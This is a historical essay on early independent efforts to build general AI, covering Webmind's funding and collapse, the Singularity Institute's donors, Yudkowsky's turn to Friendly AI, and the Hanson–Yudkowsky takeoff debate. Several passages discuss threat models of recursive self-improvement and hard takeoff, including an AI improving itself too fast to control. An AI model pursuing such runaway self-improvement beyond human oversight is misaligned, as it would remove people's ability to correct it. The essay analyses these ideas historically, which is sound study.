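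Others may have known about the designs but found nothing to test. That is a fair reason not to publish an experiment, but researchers do discuss untested theories. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which described a mind made of many simple agents, came with no working program, yet *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of it in 1991. Minsky was famous and had a major publisher, so the lack of a program was probably not enough by itself to keep a design out of the journals.

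Earlier failures may also have made researchers cautious, since many avoided the word "AI". That caution may have kept them from making bold claims of their own, but it did not stop them from discussing other people's. *AI Magazine* printed Nilsson's defence of general intelligence, and two Stanford departments sponsored Hofstadter's symposium.

Finally, specialists may have read the designs and thought them too weak to deserve an answer. Shieber's remark about people who attack the problem directly shows that this attitude existed, but only referees' reports or private correspondence could show that anyone took it toward these documents.

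Later events help to separate these explanations. In 2006 AAAI invited Kurzweil to tell its Fellows why they could be confident that AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. Notes of the talk by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, record him repeating Minsky's point that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie shoelaces. BJK (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, took the idea seriously enough to imagine a human-level program running over a weekend while its makers were away. He thought people might laugh at the fear by 2050, but he was not sure they would.

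Most of the AI researchers who spoke at a Singularity Summit in 2007 rejected a purely top-down approach to building a superintelligent AI, according to Reason (2007). Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that not everything accelerates and that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century.

Academics responded in 2006 and 2007, although nobody had a working seed AI then either. The main change was a larger audience, which suggests that their earlier silence had more to do with obscurity than with the lack of anything to test. When asked, the speakers at the Summit also gave the builders of hand-written minds an unfavourable answer. Some academics would probably have given the same answer in 2000, but the 2007 responses do not show that anyone had considered the designs by 2000.

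A simple calculation shows how little the silence should affect a reader's opinion if obscurity explains most of it. Suppose the reader gives a 5% chance that a builder's claim is sound. Journals ignore most self-published work, so let the probability of silence be 0.90 if the claim is sound and 0.99 if it is not. After finding that the journals were silent, the reader should give the claim a probability of

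(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.045 / 0.9855 ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6%. These inputs are invented, but the result will be similar whenever silence is almost as likely for good work as for bad.

Silence would be stronger evidence against the claim if specialists had read the design carefully, because they would probably have wanted to discuss a sound one. Suppose the probability of silence then falls to 0.30 for a sound claim and 0.90 for an unsound one. The same 5% probability that the claim is sound drops to about 1.7%. A reader who treats silence as a considered rejection is assuming that specialists read the design carefully, and needs evidence that they did.

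Attention would have been far more informative than silence. With the first set of figures, a sound claim has a 10% chance of getting some notice and an unsound one only 1%, so any notice would have raised the probability that a claim was sound from 5% to about 34%. A hostile notice would have needed a different calculation. The builders therefore had much to gain from a serious review, even if they were unlikely to get one.

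### What did researchers expect?

The lack of discussion in journals is weak evidence of what ordinary AI researchers believed. A survey would be better, but if anyone conducted one between 1998 and 2001, the results are not well known. Two informal polls, from 1972 and 2006, give some idea of researchers' views.

In 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Almost none expected it in less than twenty years. The rest divided roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. The twenty-year predictions had proved wrong by the time Yudkowsky started writing.

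In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI asked attendees when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen. The question was stricter than Michie's, since a person might answer "never" because of doubts about consciousness or emotion while still expecting machines to do most human work.

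If researchers in 2000 held similar views, most would have expected general AI decades later than the builders did. That is a better reason for a low starting probability than the silence, although it reflects general expectations, not a judgement of any design. Neither poll covered whether a small team could succeed or whether a program could improve itself.

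## What did investors and donors think they were funding?

Investors and donors had to spend money to support the builders, whereas academics could ignore them without losing anything. The funding therefore looks like better evidence that somebody believed the claims. How much better depends on what the funders expected in return, because people also buy shares in companies they expect to fail.

Webmind is the main case, since it had outside investors from 1998 and employed 130 people at its largest. Most of what is known about those investors comes from its founder, Goertzel. He wrote *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* on 9 April 2001, a week after the company closed, while he was phoning people to ask for new funding. He had an obvious reason to present the design as sound and the closure as bad luck, although he also criticised his own decisions freely.

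### Who paid for Webmind

The company was called Intelligenesis at first. Goertzel started it with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street market analyst who had found his writing on the web. They approached venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, and got nothing. Goertzel's explanation was that they apparently didn't have a good enough story. The money came later, from other people:

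| When | Source | Connection with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 | Pazer's family | Relatives of a co-founder |
| 1998 | Readers of a *Wall Street Journal* column about the company | A friend had introduced Goertzel to the columnist, Tom Petzinger |
| Late 1998 | A large loan | The same friend |
| Early 1999 | A small venture firm in Chicago | One partner was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law |
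| 1999 to 2001 | Andy Siciliano, a retired currency and derivatives trader, then his friends and associates | Pazer found him, and he became chief executive |

The seed money lasted about three months, and the newspaper readers' contributions kept the company going for roughly another six. A follow-up article in *The New York Times* did not bring in enough to replace them. Most of the other funders came through friends and relatives, who may invest out of loyalty, so their money is weak evidence that anyone had judged the design on its merits.

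Goertzel gave no total, but *Wired* reportedly put the company's spending at $20 million in April 2001. A rough estimate of staff costs makes that figure believable. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, an appeal for investment in his next company, Goertzel (2001) budgeted $100,000 to employ six Brazilian engineers for six months, or about $33,000 a year each. He put Brazilian labour costs at a third of American ones, which implies about $100,000 a year for an American. At one point, 60 of Webmind's 130 staff were in Brazil. If the other 70 all cost as much as Americans, the payroll was then about $9 million a year. The company operated with outside funding for three years, mostly with fewer people.

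Goertzel thought a few of the private investors understood what he was trying to do. He named two friends, the psychologists Frank Mosca and Terry Marks. Mosca had his own theory of the mind. He wrote that most of the others invested because "we looked like really smart people doing really cool stuff" in the middle of the internet boom. One of them said that whether the software would work depended on what "work" meant, but he was sure it would do something interesting.

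### The cocktail party investment

A partner in the Chicago firm raised money for Webmind by calling it "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". He told people that if the team built a thinking machine and predicted the financial markets, investors would become incredibly rich and could say they had been there from the start. If the team failed, investors could say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle".

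This can be a sensible bet for somebody who is almost sure the company will fail. Suppose an investor puts in $10,000 and gives Webmind a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the shares worth 5,000 times as much, and otherwise expects to lose everything. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The expected value of the shares is

0.001 × 5,000 × $10,000 = $50,000,

which is five times the price, although the investor has a 99.9% chance of losing the whole $10,000. The bet breaks even at a probability of 1 in 5,000. Buying the shares therefore shows only that the investor thought the chance was higher than that, and the pleasure of telling the story at parties lowers the necessary probability a little further.

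The size of the stake, as a share of the investor's wealth, would reveal more. The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked, the best fraction of one's wealth to bet is

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

With p = 0.001 and b = 4,999, f is about 0.0008, so an investor with $10 million should put in about $8,000. To invest a tenth of his fortune under the same rule, he would have to believe the chance of success was about 10%. Goertzel described Siciliano's investment as substantial but gave no figures for any investor, so the calculation cannot be done for Webmind's actual backers. Wealthy people who had read a newspaper column more likely invested a small share of their money in what they thought was a small chance of success.

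Investors could also profit without a thinking machine. Goertzel recalled that companies with no original technology and no business model were selling shares to the public very successfully. Suppose an investor in 1999 thought Webmind had a 1-in-10 chance of going public at 20 times the share price he had paid. On average, he would double his money, even if he was certain the AI would never work. He would be betting on later investors' enthusiasm, so his investment would be no evidence about AI.

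### From a thinking machine to a text sorter

Pazer had the idea of market prediction before any outside money came in. As an analyst, she had watched one group of colleagues study charts and numbers while another, in a different room, studied the news. She asked Goertzel whether his software could combine the two, and he said this would be easy compared with human-level intelligence. It would also pay the bills while the team finished the AI.

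Rogers reported in Tech Monitor that, in early tests, the company had added Webmind's reading of the news to five trading models. It claimed that profits rose by 300% to over 1,100% and that the share of winning trades rose from 57% to about 84%. Pazer expected banks to pay for anything that promised an edge, but people came to meetings, looked fascinated and did not pay. Goertzel concluded that a better way to predict the markets was almost impossible to sell, because buyers had met too many frauds and too many clever people who were fooling themselves. On his account, buyers turned the product down because they had no quick way to tell his results from everyone else's, not because they rejected his theory of mind.

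Siciliano was better placed to judge. According to Intelligenesis (1999), which announced his appointment in April of that year, he had arranged an exclusive deal between Swiss Bank Corporation and the Prediction Company, another firm that forecast markets by computer. Goertzel and Pazer tried to persuade him to start a hedge fund based on their own system. He declined for the time being, according to Goertzel because he was more interested in the internet, where entrepreneurs were becoming richer than bankers, but he still invested in the company. This is the clearest recorded refusal of any part of the plan for which a reason is given.

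In the announcement, Pazer welcomed Siciliano as someone who could lead "an artificial intelligence company", and Goertzel said that he understood the need to concentrate on finance while keeping the core AI work going. But the company later set its forecasting technology aside and turned to tools for managing information on the internet. Goertzel wrote afterward that it did so because financial funds sold for twice their earnings at the time, while internet companies sold for "infinity times earnings". He came to regard the change as the company's big mistake.

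The first such tool was meant to find worthwhile messages on financial message boards. The team first used the market predictor to choose them, which worked badly. A hundred messages saying that Microsoft was terrible might help to forecast its share price, but nobody wanted to read them. The engineers then built a separate classifier, and later a general one for sorting documents into categories. It used some code from the AI Engine but did not run on it. U.S. 1's *Artificial IQ* (2000) reported that the company signed its first commercial partnership on 7 June 2000, with NetCurrents, which monitored online opinion for public relations and investor relations agencies. The company was then three years old. NetCurrents was paying for help with sorting messages, so the deal doesn't show whether it expected a digital mind.

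Webmind continued to promise investors a more capable product, and an earlier one, than its own chief scientist expected. In its April 2001 statement, the company scheduled completion of the AI Engine, which was intended to display "true human-level intelligence", for mid-2002. That same month Goertzel, the chief scientist, told other readers to expect a first version, well below human level, 18 to 24 months after new funding.

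### Why the money stopped

In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest several million dollars, use Webmind's software and help sell it abroad. Lawyers and managers negotiated for eight months, but the media company withdrew while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer. Goertzel's side offered to concede every disputed point and change its whole business approach, but this failed, and he never learned why. Siciliano's friends promised another round of funding, but much of it fell through after the press reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. Webmind now had large debts, and new investors did not want their money to go to its creditors. After about a month of layoffs the company closed on 2 April 2001.

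Goertzel mostly blamed the market, and he had good evidence. Yahoo's shares had fallen to a tenth of their peak. Many of the internet companies that had considered buying Webmind's software were laying off staff, and larger firms were postponing their purchases. Webmind had survived similar shortages of cash in 1998 and 1999 because somebody always provided money, but in 2001 those people were short of money or had become sceptical. Goertzel reported in June that almost every company selling tools like Webmind's was failing too, though two larger ones were still doing well.

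The crash does not explain why sales had been slow during the boom or why the software was late. In April 1999 the company had promised Webmind 1.0 by the end of the year, but at the start of 2001 it had only completed version 0.5. Goertzel wrote in June that Webmind "never had a credible business model", a harsher judgement than he had made in April. He accepted much of the responsibility for its technical failures, but said that his business advice had often gone unheeded.

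The staff disagreed as well. Some who had not worked closely on the AI Engine were annoyed at the time and money it had used, while its engineers thought it ridiculous to stop when they were so close. Goertzel compared the project to a rocket that lacked only its nosecone, and imagined the financiers replying that something else would need rebuilding after that. The reply was his caricature of his backers, but they had some reason to expect more rebuilding, because the team had already rewritten the core of the system once.

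Suppose a funder in March 2001 had thought that $5 million would buy a 5% chance of finishing a human-level AI worth $10 billion. (These numbers are also invented.) The expected value would have been $500 million, a hundred times the cost, so the investment would have been worth making even after a severe fall in technology shares. If many wealthy people had believed this, one of them would probably have paid. But Webmind had very little time to find such a person, because it needed to pay its staff at once and Goertzel put the usual time to close a new investment at more than ninety days. The crash therefore explains why Webmind closed when it did, but low confidence in the AI better explains why the company depended on selling text classifiers to survive.

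Interest in the company's assets supports the same conclusion. By June, Siciliano and an unnamed large firm were preparing to bid for its intellectual property, and Goertzel thought no one else was likely to. Siciliano had spent almost two years inside the company, so his interest suggests that he thought some of the technology had value. It does not show that he expected a digital mind, since the purchase would include the market predictor.

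Goertzel meanwhile offered his supporters two ways to pay for the work. One was Cognitive Bioscience, a company that would use the AI technology to analyse data about genes and proteins. He asked members of the SL4 list for between $1,000 and $1 million each and assured them that this was not a "pie-in-the-sky pure research venture". If he raised $1 million in total, he expected the company to make a profit within about a year and to have revenue of $20 million to $80 million or more in 2003. The other was a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, which hoped to raise $500,000 in donations by the end of August to support a small core team for a year. The institute argued on its website that some of the work would benefit everyone in the long run but might not make anyone money in the short run. Goertzel's first inquiries, among people he could approach personally, indicated that the company would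 be much easier to fund, so he concentrated on that.

### The Singularity Institute's donors

Donors receive no shares, so they cannot be hoping to sell them to someone more optimistic. A donation is therefore better evidence of belief than an investment, as long as it is clear what the donor believed.

Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded the Institute with Yudkowsky, paid him a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and housed him rent-free on property they owned. Brian Atkins knew that the Institute meant to build a superintelligence. In September 2000, list member Natasha Vita-More asked whether it meant to do research on the Singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins quoted the exchange in his own message and added only that somebody else was working on publicity and conferences.

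Donors in 2001 were supporting only one theorist and a campaign for "Friendly AI", in the hope of a programming team later. When the Institute began to accept tax-deductible donations that year, it described its current work as analysing seed AI and promoting Friendly AI to other projects. *SIAI*, a later review of the Institute's accounts, has no figures for 2000 or 2001 but records that the grants of 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for work on AI.

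Yudkowsky's case for giving resembled the cocktail party pitch, with lives in place of dollars. In October 2000 Yudkowsky defended donations to another organisation, the Extropy Institute, which ran the Extropians list. He supposed that it would spend $1 million in its lifetime and contribute a hundredth of one percent to a successful Singularity. With about six billion people alive, that comes to

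6,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 600,000 lives,

or six lives for every ten dollars. He doubted that the Red Cross could save another six with a thousand dollars. The result depends almost entirely on the hundredth of one percent, for which he gave no evidence. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the Extropy Institute would save six lives per thousand dollars, and its enormous advantage over the Red Cross would disappear.

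Samantha Atkins hoped he was joking. She objected that it was not at all clear that a Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them. This is a more serious problem than an inflated estimate, because when the harm could be as large as the benefit, a donor has to know which is more likely, and multiplying by six billion also multiplies the harm of getting that wrong.

Brian Atkins replied that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity. He worried that AI researchers would otherwise do "clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly, and he was glad that some of them were becoming aware of the issue. So he wanted, at least in part, protection against other people's AI. He could have had good reason to pay for that even if he thought Yudkowsky's own design would never run, although the Institute's stated aim suggests he hoped it would.

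In November 2002 the Atkinses announced that they could no longer support the Institute materially. They blamed a long series of personal financial issues and stressed that their view of its value had not changed. They stayed on its board, which supports that claim. In a follow-up, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) reported that another major donor had provided four months of funding. He estimated that he needed about $32,000 a year to replace both the grant and the housing.

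He expected little from large foundations because he thought most had narrow interests, slow funding cycles, and committees of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He named none that had refused him, so this was a prediction. He saw better prospects in individuals and in small foundations whose founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone. Because nobody else has to agree with them, such donors are easier to persuade, but their support is also less informative.

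### Would investors have spoiled the work?

Investors were hard to find, but Yudkowsky said in January 2002 that one of the largest reasons for the Institute's nonprofit status, and perhaps the largest, was to avoid an investor with voting control who would demand something simpler to sell. He was replying to a list member posting as Reason, who had pointed out that a venture capitalist would expect to hear how an AI company could earn revenue within six months. Yudkowsky answered that six months was enough to produce a toy program "totally off the development path to general AI". A nonprofit could aim directly at seed AI and accept useful applications whenever they appeared.

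Webmind's history partly supports him. Its team spent years on forecasts, message boards and document sorting, and Goertzel later wished he could have raised five years of funding at the start, as designers of new computer chips sometimes can. But Pazer suggested market prediction before the company had any investors, and the founders needed the income because their seed money would last only three months. The pressure therefore did not come from an investor with a controlling vote, and a nonprofit also has to pay salaries. Goertzel also thought Webmind had produced too few products from its AI code, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's complaint.

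Voss tried to keep his AI company going on very little cash. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he had taken a software company public in 1987, when it employed 400 people, and sold it in 1992. Faggella, in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, adds that Voss then spent ten years studying intelligence. When Voss announced the AI company in December 2001, he sought investors as well as staff, and offered part-time work and share options. Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, invited potential investors to one-day sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would present his model of intelligence and his business plans.

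A year later, Voss was still hiring on similar terms. *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) offered applicants mainly "equity and satisfaction", with a small amount of cash. Anyone who accepted was in effect investing the salary they could have earned elsewhere. For most people, that is a much larger share of their wealth than a rich newspaper reader's stake in Webmind would be of theirs, and Voss's employees could also see the program. Their willingness to work for shares is therefore better evidence of sincere belief, though people who take such a job have usually already decided that the goal is worth pursuing.

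Voss's later experience is the best support for Yudkowsky's argument. Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* quotes him as saying that selling a product had helped validate his approach but shifted the company's attention to its customers' specific problems, and that "our AGI research was essentially halted". The Institute avoided that danger, but it depended on a few donors for a single researcher's living expenses. In November 2002 Yudkowsky was planning to live on his savings and then, if nobody came forward, look for a job.

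## What became of the projects, and what did their authors later say?

No builder produced a general AI by the date he had given. Yudkowsky had based his deadline on when he expected nanotechnology, which had not arrived by then either.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, January 2000: an AI project should finish by 2010, when nanotechnology had an even chance of existing | Neither existed in 2010 |
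| Yudkowsky, January 2001: a Singularity around 2008, from a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers | In late 2002 he decided that he was not ready to write the code |
| Webmind, April 2001: a human-level AI Engine by mid-2002 | The engine was unfinished when the money ran out |
| Goertzel, April 2001: a first version 18 to 24 months after new funding | He moved on to Novamente, still incomplete in 2002 |
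| Voss, December 2001: an effective general intelligence engine, "probably also the first" | Three years later his company was working towards the intelligence of a simple animal |

### Three-quarters of a thinking machine

Only Goertzel had a large program to show. At the start of 2001 his team had all the modules of the AI Engine running together on many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links. In April, a week after the company closed, he described two problems with it.

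One difficulty was tuning the engine's hundreds of numerical settings. Some controlled how speculative its reasoning was, others controlled what kind of associations it made, and half a dozen governed its simulated evolution. The settings affected one another, so the engineers could not find the best value for each in turn. Even 100 settings with two possible values each have 2^100, or about 10^30, possible combinations. Goertzel remarked that evolution had taken millions of years to tune the equivalent settings in the brain.

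The other was that the engine was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. If the factor was 300, a one-hour lesson would have taken twelve and a half days. This also made the tuning harder, because each experiment took so long. If the team had simply waited for computers that doubled in speed every 18 months, a 300-fold gain would have taken about twelve years.

Goertzel's quicker remedy was to redesign the engine. It had more than 750,000 lines of Java, and one of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of its thinking in about 5,000 lines of C. Most of the Java was still useful for jobs such as sharing work among machines. Goertzel expected the redesign to speed up the system by several orders of magnitude. The team could then have run its experiments, but it would not have known in advance whether a well-tuned engine would think.

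They had not tested the teaching either. Goertzel wanted Baby Webmind to understand talk of moving to a new house by comparing it with moving files between directories. He admitted that this part did not work yet, but said it might "in a few months."

Goertzel had been this hopeful before. In 1999 his team thought real intelligence was very close, but then had to rewrite the core of the system. Late in 2000 they believed they had finished the engineering and could start teaching, but then found that the engine was too slow. By April 2001 Goertzel considered it three-quarters complete. He acknowledged that the work had taken longer than he first projected, and that he had begun with a theoretical design and no experience of large software projects. He also wrote that in creative research "you can hardly ever be sure about anything", which is a good reason to distrust the forecast of 18 to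 24 months he gave other readers that same month.

Goertzel's regrets were about marketing, management and luck, and he still thought the design was right. But two of his engineers found the AI Engine too complicated and left to build their own thinking machines. One of them expected to finish in three months, working alone in his apartment in Bulgaria. A few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans stayed on without pay, some working only in the evenings and at weekends.

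Goertzel feared becoming "the Charles Babbage of AI", after the Victorian inventor who designed a mechanical computer but never managed to build it. The comparison is generous to Webmind, because Babbage's design was sound but too complicated for the technology of his day, and nobody has shown that Webmind would have worked on faster machines. The systems that now hold conversations and write code were not developed from Webmind.

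### Yudkowsky stops

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

There was no AI program to switch off. That November, the Atkinses had announced they could no longer support the Institute, but Yudkowsky did not mention money among his reasons.

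Yudkowsky stopped claiming to be ready to write code but kept the goal. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, reports that in 2006 the Institute's website was still asking for funds to create a self-improving AI. In 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion". The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its abandonment of the seed AI therefore can't be given a single date, because for a long period it still had the aim but no program.

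A message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, which a reader of the essay quoted back to him, helps explain why he kept to AI. He would have liked to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but thought it would need at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal obstacles. He believed humanity was not giving the matter enough attention to fund it. He had chosen AI partly because he thought people without much money could achieve it.

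In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky also explained why he had taken so long to stop. People interested in general AI respected those who had code, or who at least said they would write it once they had funding. Anyone who admitted they weren't ready lost status at once. Yudkowsky thought he had avoided admitting it partly because he feared how others would react, but also because he shared their attitude. This is as close as he came to explaining why he had been so confident in January 2001.

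### Danger and difficulty

Most of Yudkowsky's regret was about safety. He compared his old plan to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head. He had once assumed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. He wrote that even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not emotionally believe he could fail.

This kind of regret is little evidence of whether the plan would have worked. If anything, it rests on the assumption that the plan might have, since a program that never becomes intelligent cannot destroy the world. Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty and thought it would be vain to claim that he had nearly destroyed the world, but he also refused to excuse himself for having no code, because he had fully intended to write it.

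He said less about feasibility. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he recalled that between 1996 and 1999 he would have deliberately refused to define intelligence mathematically, and would have been reluctant to define it at all, because AI researchers tended to define it as something narrow, such as logical reasoning, then build a simple program that did it and announce that they had succeeded. But without a definition he also had no measure of progress. Gingell had found this gap when he asked how the machine would decide what counted as an improvement.

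By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky had also become stricter about forecasts. Justin Corwin of A2I2, Voss's company, had written an essay on the economic value of AI, and Yudkowsky replied on the SL4 list that nobody can say how hard a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. He said he had learned this the hard way. He missed the days when he thought he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", but now he wanted to use only algorithms whose workings he understood, within a complete theory.

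By this rule, Yudkowsky should not have offered his own earlier dates, such as his 1998 estimate of five years with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But he applied the rule unevenly. In the same message, he wrote that making a program that improves itself explosively was not easy, but was easier than making a Friendly one. So he had greatly raised his estimate of how hard it was to build a safe AI, but still thought somebody might build an unsafe one without fully understanding it.

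Corwin had become more cautious about what was feasible. He did not think that anyone would solve AI quickly, or that a handful of people could do it without funding. He expected a series of plateaus, starting with the low animal intelligence that his company was then working on, and thought a design might never get past the level of a mouse or a dolphin. This was a considerable retreat from the 2001 announcement, although he was an employee and did not claim to speak for Voss. Voss later said that selling a product had essentially halted his company's research.

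Yudkowsky complained that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. He argued that a program might make money for its owners for a while, but if they then bought it a supercomputer, it could improve itself so fast that the profitable years would never come. He had given up the 2001 schedule, but he still believed in a hard takeoff.

### What the other builders made of it

Several people who worked on general AI commented on the 2008 essay, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg thought it would take longer to solve Friendliness than to build the first powerful AI. He also thought Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small group among many, was attempting a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was a constraint on an AI's whole design, not a module to add to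 it, so working on Friendliness was already a way of working on AI.

Goertzel saw nothing unusual in trying to understand general AI before building it. He called this "theoretical AI research" and wrote that a fair number of academics did it. A more hostile commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who spends his whole life thinking about how he would write the Great American Novel. Nick Tarleton, another reader, replied that this would sound more sensible if a bad novel could destroy the world.

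The exchange shows how much Yudkowsky's approach had changed. In January 2001 he had a date, but a list member had to ask him for the team and the plan. In 2008 he offered neither code nor a date, and his critics argued about whether the benefits of his caution outweighed its drawbacks.

### The second debate with Hanson

Weeks after that essay, Hanson and Yudkowsky used a shared blog to resume their 1998 argument. By then they called the disputed event "foom", a fast rise in one AI's ability that leaves everything else far behind. Yudkowsky expected it to take weeks or hours, not years or decades.

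In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson opens by asking the reader to play a venture capitalist considering an imaginary company, UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. It will keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, so Hanson asks what would convince the investor that there was such a chance.

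The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. If a few key insights were enough to start runaway improvement, Engelbart had them years before anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically better even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped much, since most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

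Engelbart's case was better evidence than Hanson had offered ten years earlier, because Engelbart had deliberately tried to make the feedback work. Yudkowsky answered with "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools improved, but the people using them kept the same brains. Hanson replied that he could not see why an AI would gain more from its earlier successes than a team of people with tools. They had reached the same impasse in 1998, when neither could measure how quickly the next improvement becomes harder to find.

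Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap tends to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when ideas leak out, or when rivals share standards and can copy one another easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. These conditions could be checked against later AI, unlike the argument about takeoff speed.

### How a reviewer scored them

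*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the two men's debate roughly fifteen years after it began, when GPT-4 was new. It covers their blog posts, a live debate in 2011 and their later summaries, and picks out predictions that could by then be checked against strong evidence.

| Question | Better prediction, according to the review | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky, who said no | By 2011 Hanson had partly conceded |
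| Would AI arrive before scanned human brains running on computers? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Both men were very unsure of the timing |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Some commenters would have given this to Yudkowsky |
| Would one project's improvements help its rivals? | Hanson, who said yes | Little dispute |
| Did algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Commenters pointed to large gains from better algorithms |
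| Did AI need the knowledge people had accumulated? | Unclear | Go favours Yudkowsky; language models favour Hanson |
| Would progress come from a few insights or many? | Hanson, who said many | Yudkowsky does better if "few insights" means a simple design |

The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall, but allows that other weightings could produce a draw or a clear win for him. One commenter, who divided the credit differently, thought events had favoured Yudkowsky on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output.

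The row on sharing shows how much such scores depend on interpretation, because ideas spread easily between projects but learned knowledge was harder to move. In 2008 Yudkowsky concluded from the variety of AI designs that their programs could hardly exchange anything. Researchers then settled largely on neural networks, especially the transformer design, so an improvement in one project could soon benefit the rest. They could also adapt a trained network to a new task. But a commenter objected that developers cannot simply merge the knowledge in two language models, and that companies mostly train new models from scratch.

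*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* took a broader and less favourable view of Yudkowsky's record. Its author thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, citing Yudkowsky's youthful forecast about nanotechnology. The author later conceded that the examples were the first that came to mind, and that the post had not done enough to show how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserved. A critic replied that people who break new ground will get things wrong, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The author agreed that Yudkowsky was original but pointed out that an early belief may simply have been formed before the evidence supported it. For someone deciding in 2001 whether to believe the forecast for 2008, accuracy mattered more than originality.

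### The old objections after 2012

The review dates the change in AI from 2012, when researchers trained AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, on graphics chips. The chips let them make it far larger than would otherwise have been practical and still train it in a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in large training runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000.

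Faster computers account for only a small part of this. Doubling every 18 months for eight years gives a factor of about 40, and even doubling every 12 months, Moravec's faster rate, gives 256. The rest had to come mostly from using more chips, choosing chips better suited to the work and running them for longer, all of which costs money. A small team with a fixed budget would have fallen behind by a factor of hundreds at least, however clever its members were.

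Yudkowsky believed that software was the main constraint. In 2008 he roughly estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even from 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and he later blamed researchers' enormous use of computing power on their own limits. But the 2001 plan depended on a few people finding the efficient design first, and researchers made progress by finding designs that improved with more hardware.

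They also needed human knowledge, though not in the form Lenat had collected. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in 2017 to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky counted this heavily in his favour, because the program had discarded centuries of human expertise after three days of learning. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always expected that narrow tools could progress quickly. Unlike most of life, every game of Go ends with a winner, so the results always showed which of the program's changes had helped. This answers Gingell's question for Go, but leaves it open for a general mind.

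The most general systems learned from human writing instead. Google's paper on its language model PaLM 2 credits 18 authors for work on data, fewer for the design of the network, and more than 18 for the computing infrastructure. Yudkowsky had hoped to begin with two developers. Leitl had been right that people would not write a general mind by hand, but evolution did not produce it either. Programmers wrote a fairly short learning procedure, which adjusted billions of numbers inside a network to fit the data.

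Yudkowsky had wanted a seed AI to consist of code that both the programmers and the program could read. A trained network has little such code, and most of its abilities depend on numbers set by training, so it cannot make itself much more intelligent by rewriting a few thousand lines of source. It can help to design a better learning procedure, but training a successor then takes time and computing power. Each round of improvement is therefore slower than the instant rewriting Yudkowsky imagined, although a program could still speed up the rounds by doing more of the work.

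AI systems now write code and do some of the research at the companies that develop them, so part of the feedback that Yudkowsky predicted exists, but it may not sustain itself. If AI does more of the work each year but problems become harder at the same rate, improvements will arrive no faster. To test this, a company would have to hold its staff and computing power constant and measure whether each new system takes less time than the last to produce an equal gain.
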